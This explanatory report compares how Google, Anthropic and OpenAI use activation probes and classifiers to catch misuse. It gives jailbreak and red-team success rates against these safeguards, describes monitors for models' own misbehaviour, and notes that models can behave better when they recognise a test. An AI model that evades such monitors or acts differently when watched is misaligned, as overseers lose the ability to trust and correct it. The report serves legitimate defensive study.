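In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe a probe's errors in more detail. They built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks because training models to refuse is not yet robust enough. Each probe reads the activations at one middle layer while Gemini 2.5 Flash processes the prompt, and does not check the answer.

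The main difficulty was prompt length, since a Gemini prompt can run to about a million tokens. Suppose 10 consecutive harmful tokens score 5 each and 990 harmless ones score −1. A probe that averages over the whole prompt gets −0.94 and misses the attack. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected computes weighted averages over windows of 10 tokens and keeps the highest, which here would be 5. Training an older design on long prompts gave similar accuracy but took 22 times the resources of training on short ones.

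The table compares the selected probe with a simple averaging probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier.

| Test prompts | Error measured | Flash | Selected probe | Averaging probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | False alarms | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarms | 14.1% | 6.7% | 11.4% |
| Short attacks | Misses | 8.6% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
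| Attacks inside very long prompts | Misses | 6.1% | 3.0% | 99.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | Misses | 13.5% | 26.3% | 63.3% |
| Known jailbreaks | Misses | 8.7% | 2.4% | 70.5% |
| Jailbreaks written by another model | Misses | 20.7% | 42.5% | 47.6% |

The selected probe and Flash fail on different prompts, so combining them should help. Kramár and colleagues use the probe's result alone when its score is very low or very high, and send the remaining prompts to Flash. Using Flash on 8% of prompts gave fewer errors than either method alone, though the error bars are wide. Such a cascade could outperform Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. A high probe score is final in this design, whereas in Anthropic's it always leads to a second check.

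Google has since put misuse probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses. Kramár and colleagues don't say what happens when a live probe fires, or how often it does. They also warn that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks adapted to the defence.

### One set of weights, with and without safeguards

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners and Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights but extra safeguards, to the public. According to their *System Card* (2026), a probe screens all of Fable's traffic for cyberattacks and escalates suspicious conversations to a language model. If the two together flag a conversation, Anthropic's apps hand the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tell the user. The API blocks the request by default.

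Anthropic tested these safeguards on ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn known browser flaws into working attacks. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts but took 27 turns on average, so an attacker might get some help before the switch. In another test, an automated attacker got Fable to complete 5% of a set of simple cyber tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 under its usual safeguards.

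Human testers at the UK AI Security Institute also had some success, finding a jailbreak for single questions within hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get a complete one.

Comparing the two models also shows how trained behaviour differs with and without the safeguards. Across 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy, Mythos responded harmlessly to 97.09% of harmful requests and Fable to 96.94%, a difference within the margin of error. The extra classifiers cover only a few subjects, such as cybersecurity and biology, and in other areas harmless responses come almost entirely from the model's training. These probes are therefore a much narrower safeguard than a constraint meant to catch harm in general.

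Fable refused only 0.01% of the harmless requests in the same set of tests. That figure leaves out some of the inconvenience to users, because Anthropic acknowledged at launch that it had tuned the classifiers cautiously and that harmless requests sometimes trigger them. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of biology questions affected "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic kept the arrangement for the next version. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes the two as the same model, with classifiers added to Fable.

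### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI added activation classifiers with GPT-5.6. It says that it trains these models to be safe and that, on the Sol and Terra versions, the classifiers monitor sensitive subjects and can intervene. According to the security company NeuralTrust, they intervene by pausing the answer while a separate check determines whether to block or resume it. That would make the method a form of detection, since it doesn't change the activations.

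OpenAI calls the arrangement "more than the sum of its parts" and says that Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. That figure covers all the cyber safeguards together, so it can't show how much the activation classifiers contributed or whether they work better alongside the training.

For its next model, Astra, OpenAI returned to training to improve refusals. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. It doesn't report how many of the remaining 8.5% the classifiers catch, so it doesn't show how well trained refusal and the classifiers complement each other.

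OpenAI also uses activation classifiers internally to monitor for misbehaviour by the models themselves. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes classifiers that run at every token during training and testing with tools. They pass flagged activity to automated investigators that use more compute and examine the model's actions and reasoning. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

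This monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the activity it monitors, far more than Anthropic's 1%. The difference probably comes from OpenAI's later stages, which investigate whole sequences of actions, since this takes much more work than classifying a conversation. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe requires negligible compute.

### The safeguard that may have steered

The original system card for Fable 5 described another safeguard, which Anthropic would apply without telling users. It was aimed at people using the model to develop competing frontier models. Willison (2026) quotes the passage, which says that Anthropic would limit the model's effectiveness "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". LoRA is one form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning.

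*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers objected to the limits within hours, because a user could receive a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it. Anthropic had estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff", and made the safeguard visible. According to Anthropic's revised system card, requests that trigger the safeguard now go to an Opus model, as flagged cyber requests do.

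This passage comes closest to reporting activation steering in a live product, but it lists three possible methods and doesn't establish that Anthropic used steering vectors on any real request. The methods were also meant to make the model less capable at certain work, not to move an unsafe answer back towards a safe one.

Anthropic steers activations in testing. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, so Anthropic suppressed Mythos 5's internal representations of being evaluated. Anthropic also steered the model against awareness of being graded, which changed how the model communicated in coding tasks. Customers don't see the answers from these tests, so researchers can tolerate side effects that would be unacceptable in a product.

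Google's published approach combines fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with filters outside the model and system instructions that apply under certain conditions (Google, 2026). It doesn't include activation steering.

### Why detect and not correct?

The companies explain why they use probes, but their reasons for not correcting activations have to be inferred. The extra computation is unlikely to be the main reason, since BarrierSteer needs only a few milliseconds per corrected token.

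False alarms are a more plausible reason. If Anthropic's probe triggered a correction immediately, about 99% of the corrected answers would be ones that the full system accepts. In the two-stage design, a false alarm uses a little compute and leaves the answer unchanged. A company could delay corrections until the second check, but by then it can simply refuse the request or use another model.

Handing the request to an older model also gives the user a normal answer from a system the company has already tested. A steered answer may be incoherent or slightly wrong, and the strongest protection from the Constitutional Adapters came with many more refusals of harmless requests. The user can also see a block or a change of model, which is a practical advantage after the reaction to Fable's hidden safeguard.

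Keeping the safety check separate from the model's weights lets a company offer different levels of access, because a separate check is easier to switch off for one customer than trained refusal is. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* reports that approved defenders can use Sol without the system-level cyber safeguards, though the model itself may still refuse some requests.

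A separate check is also easier to update, and updates can slow attackers down. The testing company Trajectory Labs had a jailbreak that worked against an earlier version of Fable's safeguards, and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. (It tested a version of Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards.)

A probe still has to be trained on the activations of the model it monitors. When Anthropic put nearly the same defence on Opus 4.8 for a public contest, it could reuse the text classifier but had to train a new probe. A developer with the training data and access to the model's internals can do this easily. A business that receives only text from someone else's model can't run a probe or correct activations, so it has to rely on text classifiers or the developer's safeguards.

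Cunningham and colleagues suggest that future systems could use the classifier's signals directly in choosing a model's next token. That would link detection more closely to correction, although it would change the choice of words and not necessarily the activations.
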